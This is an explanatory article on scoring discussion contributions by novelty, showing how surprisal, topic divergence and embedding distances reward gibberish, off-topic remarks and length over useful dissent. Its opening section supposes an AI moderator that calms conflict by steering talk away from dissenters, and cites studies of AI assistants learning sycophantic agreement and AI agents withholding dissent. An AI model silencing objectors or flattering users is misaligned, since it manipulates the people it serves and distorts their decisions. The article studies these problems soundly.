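# Scoring contributions by their novelty to the group, and why such scores reward noise

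## Scoring a contribution by its distance from the group

A novelty score measures how far one contribution to a discussion departs from what the group has already said. A contribution is anything one member adds to the group's shared record, such as a chat message, comment, speech or prediction. The earlier contributions used for comparison form the group baseline. The less a contribution resembles anything in the baseline, the higher its score. Researchers have used such measures to study students working in teams and to reward interviewing software for drawing out new information.

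The score also appeals to people who worry about systems that manage discussion. A company might train an AI moderator to keep conflict down. The moderator could do this by calming people who insult each other, but it could do it just as well by steering the conversation away from anyone who disagrees. Giving the moderator a bonus for contributions that depart from the group would discourage it from silencing objectors, because it would lose a bonus for every objection that failed to appear.

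### The case for rewarding departure

The worry has some basis. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that AI assistants trained on human ratings learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. They add that the system around a model, including its chat interface and the way its makers collect feedback, can reward agreement and penalise "principled friction" even if the model itself represents many views. Their test was small and covered two models since replaced by newer ones, so the paper is more useful for its argument than for its test results.

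Rules for ranking comments can have a similar effect. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, took comments on campus protests from two online sessions of about 300 participants each and selected eight comments per question. One of their rules favoured comments with approval across the political left, centre and right. It left 15% of participants without a single selected comment that they approved of. Yet a text classifier that favoured qualities such as curiosity and respect left out only 4%, and ranking by sheer number of approvals did worst, at 18%. A preference for common ground can therefore hide legitimate views, but how many it hides depends heavily on the rule. (The approvals were partly statistical estimates, since nobody votes on every comment.)

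*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), however, reviews experiments in which an AI mediator already gave minority opinions extra weight. The mediator, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements for a divided group to agree on. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the drafts it revised after participants had written critiques gave minority opinions more than their share. A dissent bonus would add to that extra weight.

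What does a group lose when dissent goes missing? Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied the question with teams of AI agents on hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds some facts privately and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them. They counted an agent as withholding dissent when its private answer differed from the majority's and it stated the majority's answer anyway. In their mathematical model, a team that starts with a wrong majority can recover only if its withholding rate stays below a critical value,

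c* = γ / (γ + a).

Here γ is the net correction rate, or how much more often agents who meet disagreement move from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The *a* term is the rate at which agents who go along with the majority come to accept its answer privately. With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55, so the team can recover if its members suppress fewer than about 55% of their disagreements.

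The experiments broadly fitted the model. Agents told to value cohesion withheld more, and their teams gained less from discussion. Forcing every agent to withhold nearly removed the gain. But forcing every agent to speak its mind raised the gain for only one of the four models in that follow-up test, because agents built on the other three already agreed in private. A bonus for dissent can bring out disagreement only if members are holding some back.

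Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, explain why voiced disagreement should help. When one person denies what another has asserted, each expects the other to give reasons, so the group gets more evidence. Each side then looks for support for its own position and looks harder for flaws in the opposing one. Disagreement among well-informed people is also itself a reason for everyone to be less confident. These benefits aren't limited to matters of taste, and they cite evidence that groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a standard logic puzzle. They limit the claim to *relevant* disagreement, since other kinds need not improve anything.

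In *DeliChess* (2026), people solved chess puzzles alone and then discussed them in groups. Groups improved more when their members' solo solutions had varied more in quality (a correlation of about 0.3). Variation in which moves the members had picked had no detectable correlation with improvement (0.08). These correlations don't establish a cause, but they suggest that difference alone is a poor proxy for whether someone in the group has a better answer. Some groups started with a strong answer and abandoned it during discussion.

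Some working systems already favor messages that differ from the group's. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate among AI agents in which a filter passes on the messages that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The rationale is that N equally reliable answers with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Across six sets of questions and four small language models, average accuracy rose by 2 to 10 percentage points over ordinary debate, but the system also showed agents one another's confidence and the previous vote, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain. The argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal reliability, which means that an unusual answer is as likely to be good as a common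 one.

Evidence from people is thinner. *From Discourse to Dynamics* (Park, Shariff and colleagues, 2025) analysed 263 undergraduates who played a physics game in teams of three. The students who learned most had an average "newness" score of 4.33, against 0.71 for those who learned least (d = 0.38, a small-to-medium effect). The high-learning group's scores had a standard deviation of 15.43, more than three times their mean, so a few students with extreme scores probably account for much of the gap.

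### Seven comments about a street

In a hypothetical meeting, residents are discussing whether to close a shopping street to cars. Most comments so far concern residents' safety: speeding, the school crossing, and an elderly neighbour who no longer goes out alone. Then seven new comments arrive.

Four properties help tell them apart. A comment is new if the group has not yet heard its content, and true if what it says is correct. It is relevant if it bears on whether to close the street, and useful if it puts the group in a better position to decide.

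| Kind | Comment | New | True | Relevant | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "The street would be safer without cars." | No | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Supporting detail | "Two cyclists were hit at the school crossing last winter." | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dissent with evidence | "When gas works closed the street last May, the shops took a fifth less money." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
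| Mistaken dissent | "The shops would lose nearly all their trade, because almost every customer drives." (Most of them walk.) | Yes | No | Yes | Only if someone checks it |
| Off-topic complaint | "The library has cut its Saturday hours again." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Provocation on the topic | "People who can't cross a road by themselves shouldn't be having children." | Yes | Makes no factual claim | On its surface | No |
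| Random words | "Lantern seventeen of copper drift wheat below." | Yes | Makes no claim | No | No |

The comment about takings in May deserves the largest reward. It is valued dissent, meaning disagreement that gives the group a reason or fact it lacked and could use. It can be useful without winning the argument, since the residents might still close the street but set aside hours for deliveries, which is a better plan than they would have made without the figure. The detail about the cyclists also deserves some reward, although it supports the majority, because it ties a general fear to a specific place and date. The repetition shows that one more person shares a view, which matters when counting supporters but adds no new reason.

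The mistaken dissent is harder to judge. The group would not want to reward a false claim, especially not as highly as the May figures. But it also would not want members to keep quiet until they are certain, because a wrong claim about customers may lead somebody to stand outside the shops and count them. A sensible rule would neither penalize nor reward such errors.

The library complaint is sincere and accurate but off topic. The remark about parents is trolling, which means posting in bad faith to provoke or disrupt, whether on or off the topic. Trolling depends on the speaker's intent, and a sincere but tactless resident might write the same sentence. However, hostility can be separated from disagreement to some extent. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) reports that political controversy and toxicity "are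 not inherently linked", and that the framing of a post plays a large part. The string of random words is noise, which means content that carries no information about the question. The mistaken dissent is not noise, because it concerns the street even though it is wrong about it.

### Three choices in every score

Anyone who builds a novelty score has to decide who counts as the group, how far back the baseline reaches, and how to represent a text so that a computer can compare it with others.

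The choice of group can reverse a result. The May figures are new to the residents, but they are a repetition if the record also includes a letter that the traders' association sent beforehand. The designer must also decide whether to count each comment or each speaker equally. If each comment counts equally, one resident who speaks twenty times can pull the baseline towards a single opinion.

With a short baseline, a point made an hour ago can count as new. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, had the language model GPT-5 rate remarks from televised debates on a four-point scale, as part of a measure they suggest as a possible reward signal. When the model was given only the last three remarks, its novelty ratings differed by an average of 0.65 points from those it gave when it also had a summary of the earlier discussion. Its relevance ratings differed by only 0.13. With a long baseline,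 a late comment that usefully revives a forgotten objection gets a low score.

The simplest way to represent a text is as a list of the things it mentions. *YIELD* (2026) rewards an interviewing program for each person, place, event or other item in the respondent's reply that has not come up before. Items that the interviewer mentioned first don't count, so the program can't gain reward by giving the respondent names to repeat.

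Other scores use probabilities. Some describe a text by its topic mixture, a probability distribution that gives each topic a share, with the shares summing to one. The meeting so far might be 80% about safety, 10% about trade and 10% about everything else. The comment about takings in May would be nearly all trade, and a score can measure how badly the meeting's mixture predicts it. Others use a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, and give high marks to texts that have a low probability under the model.

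Entropy measures how uncertain the next outcome from a distribution is. If every comment concerns safety, the topic of the next one is certain and the entropy is zero. If comments fall evenly across four topics, identifying the next comment's topic takes two yes-or-no questions, so the entropy is two bits. *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949) connects entropy with "missing information", which depends on how many alternatives remain possible.

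The word "information" has a narrow sense in this theory. Weaver (1949) warned in *Scientific American* that a message heavy with meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, Weaver separated the technical problem of quantifying information from problems of meaning and truth, and from problems of how information affects what people do. Entropy belongs to the technical problem, so it doesn't measure whether a comment is true or helps anyone decide.

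An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often several hundred, that serve as the coordinates of a point in a space. A model trained on large amounts of text places passages of similar meaning close together, so "the street would be safer without cars" is placed near "traffic here is dangerous" although the two share few words. A contribution's novelty is then its distance from the points of the group's existing contributions. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes an AI devil's advocate that compares embeddings to check that its messages are new before it argues a minority's case.

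In the street meeting, the repetition is close to the baseline under any of these representations, and the detail about the cyclists is fairly close. The May figures are further away, as the score's designer would hope, but the false claim about customers, the library's opening hours and the random words are too. The insult to parents may well be far away as well, because nobody had spoken in that way before. A missing fact, an error, a change of subject, bad faith and nonsense can all produce the distance that the score measures. The question to test is whether any choice of group, baseline and representation ranks the May figures above the rest, or whether the score also needs information about relevance, later use or effect on the decision.

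## Measures based on probability

Scores based on a language model are the most direct of the probability-based measures because they depend on a comment's exact wording. An older approach compares only topic mixtures.

### Surprisal under a language model

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of a probability. With logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit, so a word with one chance in two carries one bit and a word with one chance in 1,024 carries ten. For a comment of n words that follows a discussion C, the surprisals of the words add up to the surprisal of the whole comment:

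S = −Σ log₂ p(w_t | C, w_1 … w_(t−1)), with t running from 1 to n.

A rare word doesn't always score high, because each word's probability depends on what came before it. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, use the example of "protein", a fairly rare word that is easy to predict in a sentence about eating fish. In the recorded conversations they studied, speakers averaged about 4 bits a word, and more than a tenth of all words carried less than half a bit.

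Adding up the bits for every word favours long comments. Suppose a model gives each word of the random string in the street meeting a probability of about 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The string's seven words then total 93 bits. If the 15 words about the shops' takings in May average 6 bits, they total 90. A resident who repeats the safety argument in 50 words needs an average of only 2 bits a word to reach 100 and score higher than both.

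Dividing by the number of words removes this advantage. The random string now scores 13.3, the May figures 6 and the repetition 2. But *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) found that longer phrases referring to a person or thing have lower average surprisal, because they contain more words like "the" and "of", which are easy to predict. A terse comment made mostly of nouns can therefore outscore a full sentence with the same content. Chen and colleagues also computed a version that divides a remark's average by the typical average for remarks of the same length. This corrects for length, but random words still score high because they are improbable at any length.

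No text scores higher on average surprisal than random words. *The quoter model* (2017), a study of how written information spreads between people, explains this using the entropy rate. This is the average number of bits a reader who knows the earlier words still needs to identify the next one. It is highest for completely random text, because the earlier words give no help.

Average surprisal also rewards rare words. "Retailers would suffer pecuniary detriment" adds nothing to "shops would lose money", but its words are rarer. One correction is to score a comment twice, with and without the earlier discussion, and take the difference, so that much of the surprisal due to a word's general rarity cancels out. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, did this for 87 stories that people and AI models wrote in alternating turns. Most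 scores were negative, since knowing the story makes the next turn easier to predict. People's turns averaged −1.42 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) and the models' turns −2.08.

Random words would score about zero on this scale, because the story gives little help in predicting them. Zero is well above the average for either kind of author. The study didn't test that case. Before scoring, Fundal and Bizzoni discarded the stories in which people had typed gibberish.

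Even a perfect language model would measure only how improbable a comment was. A separate quantity, called Bayesian surprise, comes closer to measuring how far the comment should change people's beliefs.

### KL divergence between topic mixtures

The usual topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each topic as a probability distribution over words. It estimates the topics and each text's mixture of them from a collection of texts, and ignores the order of the words. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how badly an earlier comment's mixture, b, predicts the new comment's mixture, s:

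KL(s | b) = Σ s_i log₂(s_i / b_i).

Here s_i and b_i are the shares of topic i in the two comments. The divergence is zero if the mixtures match. It is largest when the new comment spends most of its length on a topic that the earlier one barely touched. The novelty of contribution j is the average divergence from the last w contributions:

N_w(j) = (1/w) Σ KL(s_j | s_(j−d)), with d running from 1 to w.

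*Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2017), a study of parliamentary speeches, made the formula widely known.

Suppose every comment in the window is 70% about safety, 20% about shop trade and 10% about anything else, so the window's average has the same shares. The comment about takings in May is 20% safety, 70% trade and 10% anything else. Its safety term is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.7), or −0.361. Its trade term is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.2), or 1.265, and the last term is zero because that share is the same in both. The total is about 0.90 bits. The table gives the same calculation for three other texts, along with scores on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant explained below.

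| Text | Safety, trade, anything else | KL (bits) | Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-repetition | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Dissent about shop trade | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Off-topic complaint | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.54 |
| Text spread evenly over the topics | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The May figures score far above the repetition, as the designer would want, but the complaint about library hours scores nearly three times as high as the May figures. The evenly spread text can stand in for the random words, because words that belong to no particular topic give the model no evidence for one topic over another. This text scores about half as high as the May figures.

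So the choice of representation determines which kind of noise or distraction scores highest. A topic model may not score random words as novel, but it ranks the off-topic comment first, while average surprisal ranks the random words first. Neither ranks the May figures first. The topic model also can't distinguish the May figures from the false claim that nearly all customers drive, because both comments are mostly about trade. It may score the insult to parents as a repetition, since words like "road" and "children" already belong to the safety topic.

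*The quoter model* notes that shuffling a text destroys much of its information but leaves its word frequencies unchanged. Because topic mixtures don't depend on word order, shuffling the comment about takings into nonsense would change neither its topic mixture nor its novelty score.

The formula also compares a new comment with each earlier one separately rather than with the group's overall mixture. If two earlier comments have mixtures of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), a new comment exactly at their average, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), still scores 0.18 bits, more than four times as much as the near-repetition in the table. So when a group's members talk about different things, even a fair summary of the discussion scores as somewhat novel.

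### Jensen–Shannon divergence

KL divergence is infinite if the new comment contains a topic that had a share of zero in an earlier one. It also depends on direction. A comment spread evenly over the three topics scores 2.85 bits against a baseline of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), while a comment with that narrow mixture scores 1.42 bits against an even baseline. In this example, broadening a narrow discussion scores twice as high as narrowing a broad one.

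The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares both mixtures with the point halfway between them, m = (s + b)/2:

JS(s, b) = ½ KL(s | m) + ½ KL(b | m).

Both of those comparisons now give 0.40 bits. The divergence can't exceed one bit, which it reaches only if the two mixtures share no topics. *News Information Decoupling* (Nielbo, Baglini and colleagues, 2021) uses it instead of KL divergence in the windowed formula.

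In the street example, the change lowers every score but keeps their order the same. The library complaint now scores 2.6 times as high as the May figures, down from 2.8 times. The upper limit restricts how much a disruptive resident can score with one comment, but not how many comments they can post.

Nielbo and colleagues used the measure on the front pages of Danish newspapers in early 2020. Between the country's first case of Covid-19 and its lockdown, novelty fell in the two papers they examined most closely, because the virus, one of the most important stories of the year, was displacing other subjects. A group that concentrates on an urgent problem will likewise get low novelty scores, even if each comment helps to solve it.

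### Window length, number of topics, smoothing and short texts

Suppose the last five comments had the baseline mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the fifteen before them were about shops, with a mixture of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The May figures score 0.90 bits with a window of five but only 0.23 with a window of twenty, because their mixture exactly matches that of the older comments. The library complaint scores 2.56 with either window, since nobody has discussed anything like it. A longer window can therefore lower the score for a new fact about an old subject without lowering the score for changing the subject.

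Barron and colleagues tried windows of one to 5,000 speeches, the longest covering roughly three months of debate, and report that their novelty results were stable across that range. But those results were averages over many speeches by the same people, and a bonus for an individual comment lacks the stability that this averaging provides.

The number of topics affects the gap between dissent and distraction. If the model has only two topics, safety and everything else, the May figures score 0.77 bits and the library complaint 1.39, closer together than in the three-topic version. Merging topics can never raise a KL score, but splitting them can. The score also depends on which topics the model includes. A model with no topic that covers libraries may assign the complaint to its existing topics and give it a modest score.

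Researchers have no settled way to choose the number of topics. In *Context is Key(NMF)*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Hicke and colleagues (2024) tracked Chinese-language news sites in Europe with models of 10, 25 and 50 topics. They concentrated on the 10-topic version because it gave the clearest signals around known political events, but someone scoring a live meeting has no list of known events to check against. They also warn that the standard topic model is sensitive to its settings and to how the text is cleaned.

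Smoothing gives some probability to things that have not yet occurred, so that a new word or topic doesn't produce an infinite score. How much probability to give is partly arbitrary, and KL divergence is very sensitive to it. If the baseline share of "anything else" drops from 10% to 1%, and trade's share rises to make up the difference, the library complaint's KL score rises from 2.56 to 5.5 bits, while its Jensen–Shannon score rises only from 0.54 to 0.73.

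Scores based on simple counts have the same problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scored short answers from 105 language models by how improbable each answer was among those of the other models, after adding one to the counts. With this method, the same answer gets a different score if the amount added or the size of the group changes. Suppose twenty residents each choose their main worry from a list of five, and all choose safety. Adding one to every count gives an unchosen worry a probability of 1/25 and a score of 4.6 bits. Adding a half instead gives it a probability of 1/45 and a score of 5.5 bits. With 200 residents and one added to every count, its probability is 1/205 and its score is 7.7 bits.

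*The One-Word Census* samples each model's answers repeatedly and counts the distinct ones, to check whether a model with a high score is "original and steady" or "merely noisy". A moderator could do this with AI participants, but residents would soon tire of answering the same question.

Group size also distorts scores that use ordinary words. *All Who Wander* (2015) compared Reddit users' posts with a language model of everything their community had written that month. Words that hardly anyone else used added more to the score in large communities than in small ones. The study therefore repeated the comparison with only the 100 or 1,000 most common words on Reddit, or with parts of speech alone. This makes communities easier to compare but would work poorly for finding dissent, because new facts are often expressed in uncommon words.

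Averages are again less affected by noise. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) scored newcomers' posts against a smoothed model of the word pairs that a forum's core users wrote each week. The trends matched those from an embedding-based measure for three of the four groups of newcomers.

Short comments give a topic model little evidence. A simplified model might start with one imaginary word in each topic and then add the real words. Two words about trade then produce a mixture of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which scores 0.79 bits against the baseline, while twenty words about trade produce (0.04, 0.91, 0.04), which scores 1.77 bits. The longer comment scores more than twice as much even if its other eighteen words add nothing of substance. A comment with no recognisable words stays at the even mixture and still scores 0.47 bits.

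Longer texts don't guarantee good detection either. Christophe, Velcin and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect novelty in textual data streams?*, simulated collections of 100-word documents in which one new topic appeared among nine steady ones. A method that compared each day's topics with earlier ones by Jensen–Shannon distance did very poorly at identifying the documents that introduced the new topic. Its inventors had built it to find new topics, not individual documents, but a bonus for individual comments requires identifying individual documents.

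### Agreement with human judgement

Several recent studies score the turns of a conversation with language-model probabilities, mostly to compare the participants. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, analysed stories that museum visitors wrote with an AI model over more than 3,000 exchanges. The visitors' turns had higher average surprisal than the AI's. The difference could reflect fresher ideas from the visitors, or it could arise because a language model writes by choosing likely words, to which another model will also tend to assign high probability. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses similar probabilities to test whether one person's earlier messages help to predict another's next message.

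Novelty scores can differ from a reader's impression. In one story from Fundal and Bizzoni, a turn mentioning a mild-mannered mother and a Puritanical father scored −0.38, while a later turn about something smuggled out of Pakistan in hollow tubing scored −1.21. By this measure the parents were the more novel development, which few readers would guess.

Chen and colleagues compared surprisal with people's ratings of how far each remark advanced a discussion, and found that summed surprisal tracked the ratings slightly less well than the remark's length did.

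The evidence on novelty itself is better for single words. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with people's ratings of metaphor novelty for about 15,000 metaphorical words from a large collection of English texts. The correlations for five models, from the small GPT-2 to a billion-parameter Llama model, ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, and oddly, the smallest model had the highest.

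Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, offer an explanation. They found that the rarity of a word in everyday English predicted the same ratings better than surprisal did, with a correlation of 0.66. In one small model they followed through training, surprisal correlated best with the ratings very early on (0.62), when it was also almost perfectly correlated with word rarity (0.95). As training continued, its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.45. So surprisal was mostly detecting rare words when it matched the ratings best, and a better language model doesn't necessarily measure novelty better. It is uncertain how far this carries over to whole comments, since a comment can make a new point entirely in common words.

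Surprisal is also unreliable for comparing very unlikely statements. *Shades of Zero* (2025) compared it with people's ratings of how likely various events were, including impossible events and inconceivable ones. Surprisal predicted the ratings well overall, but it didn't capture the difference between the impossible and the inconceivable. It also varied widely among events that people rated as having almost no chance of happening. A novelty score based on surprisal would therefore give different bonuses to statements that people consider about equally unlikely.

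## Measures based on text embeddings

A topic model needs a list of topics, and surprisal depends on a speaker's exact words. An embedding has neither restriction because it can place any text in the same space, whatever its subject or wording.

### From text to vector

Older methods such as GloVe give each word one fixed vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in billions of words of text. A designer represents a whole comment by adding or averaging the vectors of its words. Newer models split the comment into tokens and adjust each token's vector to its context, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" and next to "loan". Many of them then average the token vectors (pooling) and scale the result to a length of one.

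Which texts an embedding model places close together depends on how it was trained. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together won't necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two use different words. A resident who merely answered a neighbour's question could therefore receive a novelty bonus.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the cosine distance is one minus that:

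d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

### Distance from the average, the nearest comment and the whole set

Let e_1 … e_n be the vectors of the group's earlier comments and x the vector of the new one, all with a length of one. The centroid is the group's average direction, which *Gap Detection* (2026) defines as

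c = Σ e_i / ‖Σ e_i‖,

and the simplest novelty score is d(x, c). Another option is to average d(x, e_i) over all the earlier comments. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) computed both scores for AI agents' successive attempts at machine-learning problems. They are closely related. The average distance equals 1 − L cos(x, c), where L is the length of the group's average vector, so for any given baseline the two scores rank new comments in the same order.

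*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that in a large set of texts, L² is almost exactly the average cosine between pairs. A low L therefore suggests that the group is divided and that its centroid represents nobody.

The nearest-neighbour score uses only the most similar earlier comment:

N(x) = min d(x, e_i).

*What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026), which recommends quotations to writers, instead averages the distance to the k nearest texts. *LLM Review* (2026), in a study of AI-written stories, also fits an ellipsoid to the set's embeddings and measures how much its volume grows when a story is added.

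Suppose traders have joined the street meeting. In a two-dimensional space, two comments about safety point at 0° and 10°, and two about shop trade point at 80° and 90°. The centroid points at 45°, where nobody stands. Three new comments arrive:

- A resident repeats the first safety comment (0°).
- Another proposes closing the street only around school hours, so that shops can still take deliveries. This combines both subjects, so it points at 45°.
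- The third is the complaint about library hours (150°).

| New comment | From centroid | Average of all four | Nearest | Two nearest | Three nearest | Area multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| School-hours proposal | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Library complaint | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 6.6 |

The centroid score gives the proposal the lowest possible novelty score, although nobody had suggested anything like it. Repeating one camp's position scores higher. The nearest-neighbour score correctly ranks the proposal above the repetition, and so does the average over the two nearest comments. With three nearest, the repetition scores higher again, because each camp has made only two comments and the repetition's third neighbour has to come from the other camp. So k, the number of neighbours averaged,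 shouldn't exceed the number of comments from the smallest camp, which a designer may not know in advance.

Every score in the table ranks the library complaint first.

The nearest-neighbour score may be close to zero for a comment that gives the exact takings for May if somebody has already remarked vaguely that takings might change. It also puts people who speak late at a disadvantage, because the score for a given comment can't rise as the record grows.

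Volume is difficult to calculate for a short meeting. Twenty comments span at most 19 dimensions, so in a space with several hundred dimensions the ellipsoid is flat and its volume is zero. The designer has to add artificial spread in every direction, and the amount is as arbitrary as the smoothing in a KL score.

The Vendi score avoids this problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that it estimates the effective number of different texts in a set. The score is exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines between all pairs of text embeddings, divided by the number of texts. These eigenvalues show how the set's variety is divided among independent directions. The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and equals the number of texts if their embeddings are all at right angles to each other.

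Suppose a group has posted ten comments, five repeating one message and five repeating another, unrelated message. The Vendi score is 2. Adding another copy of either message lowers the score to 1.99. Adding instead a comment whose embedding is at right angles to both messages raises it to 2.55, whether that comment is a fact the group was missing, a complaint about the library or a string of random words.

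### Rare words and long comments

Raw distances are hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the embeddings. Liu and Shu embedded Reddit comments about politics with three models and found that random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 under DeBERTa, 0.52 under BGE and 0.11 under mpnet. A cosine distance of 0.3, or a similarity of 0.7, would therefore be unusually large under DeBERTa and unusually small under mpnet. Any fixed threshold for a bonus has to be set separately for each model.

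Rare words especially distort older word vectors such as GloVe. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, studied a test in which a person or model lists nouns that are as unrelated as possible. GloVe vectors partly reflect how common a word is, which can inflate the distances for uncommon nouns. Scores from Sentence-BERT, a newer model, depended less on rarity but ranked the answers similarly to GloVe (a correlation of 0.73). Using Sentence-BERT therefore reduces the advantage of writing "pecuniary detriment" for "lost money". Noise remains a problem, since no family of language models outscored nouns drawn at random.

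Comment length can greatly affect embedding distances, depending on the model. Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Under BGE, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.45 at ten words to 0.61 at 150, so the average distance fell by nearly a third. Under DeBERTa the cosine rose from 0.90 to 0.97, while under mpnet it barely changed. Longer comments also lay closer to the overall average direction under DeBERTa and BGE. The correlation between closeness and the logarithm of length was 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. A score based on distance from the centroid would therefore favour short comments under either of these two models.

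This fault had already produced a false finding in an earlier study by Liu, which reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022 while liberals' changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained.

The same replacement would be an easy way to test a meeting's novelty score, because any pattern that remains afterward is probably due to length. Liu and Shu correct for length by comparing comments only with others in the same length band. They warn against the common alternative of subtracting the average vector and rescaling the remainder, because that can reverse a real effect.

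Length may be only part of the cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that texts crowd together mainly because of pooling and changes of meaning within a text. Pooling can hide a new point. If four sentences of a comment point in the group's direction and a fifth is at right angles to it, the average of the five is only 14° from the group's direction, a distance of 0.03. The fifth sentence alone would have scored 1. Residents would therefore earn more by posting each new point separately than by explaining how it relates to the discussion.

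### Negation

"The street would not be safer without cars" contradicts the majority's position at the meeting but shares nearly all its words. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how embedding models handle such pairs. Under the model bge-base, the test sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with a close paraphrase and 0.96 with its negation. For this example, eight of the nine models gave the negation a higher similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same.

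Across a larger set of sentences, the original was closer to its own negation than to a sentence with a very different meaning in 99% of cases. This closeness isn't necessarily a mistake, since a negation stays on the subject, but it means a novelty score would nearly always rate a change of subject above a flat denial. The negation was still closer in 52% of cases when people had judged the other sentence roughly similar to the original, and in about 23% when the other sentence was a near-paraphrase.

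Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compared the effect of inserting "not" into a sentence with that of inserting "a" or "the". They measured the overlap between the two sets of similarities, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for none. GroNLP, a Dutch model, separated them almost perfectly on short Dutch phrases, with an overlap of 0.02, but its overlap rose to 0.29 on Dutch web text with many longer sentences. An mpnet model had an overlap of about 0.95 or more on every dataset. It also resisted the length problem best, so a designer may have to choose between sensitivity to negation and resistance to the length problem. However, Keuren and colleagues inserted the words at random positions, and many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical.

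The problem persists in larger models that receive explicit instructions. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) asked models to find arguments for or against a claim. On their main test set, 39.7% of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved took the wrong side. Further training on matched pairs of opposing arguments cut this to 2%, but on another test set, the share of arguments that took the right stance on the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Re-ranking the original model's results with a second model hardly helped, as 38.5% of the arguments still took the wrong side.

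Cao tried a lighter fix that leaves the model unchanged. It gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, but keeps the original weights for tasks that depend on topic. A novelty score needs both kinds of information at once, because it has to reflect both whether a contribution denies an earlier one and whether it has gone off topic.

A flat denial may contain no new fact, so it doesn't deserve the same reward as the May figures, but it invites the other side to give reasons, which Fazelpour and Fleisher count among the main benefits of disagreement. A score that treats the denial as repetition rewards an objector more for mentioning the library's hours than for saying the majority is wrong.

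### Gibberish and word order

Researchers have measured where embedding models place gibberish much less thoroughly than where they place negation. *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) compared random words with real answers to questions. The average cosine similarity was about 0 under a Sentence Transformers model and about 0.5 under Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Random words would thus get a cosine distance of about 1 under the first model and about 0.5 under the second.

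In an informal test reported on OpenAI's forum, *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002's embedding*, a user of an older OpenAI model found that the embeddings of junk strings were close together, though the user had expected them to be far apart. If that is typical, a nearest-neighbour score would reward the first piece of gibberish but give little to the next, while a centroid score could keep rewarding gibberish until it made up much of the record.

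Adding gibberish to a repeated comment can also make it look newer. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) identifies odd tokens that, when repeated in a sentence, pull its similarity to other sentences towards the model's average similarity between pairs of tokens. That average was about 0.8 in one model. If a repeated safety comment had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original, adding these tokens would move the similarity towards 0.8, and the comment would score as more novel.

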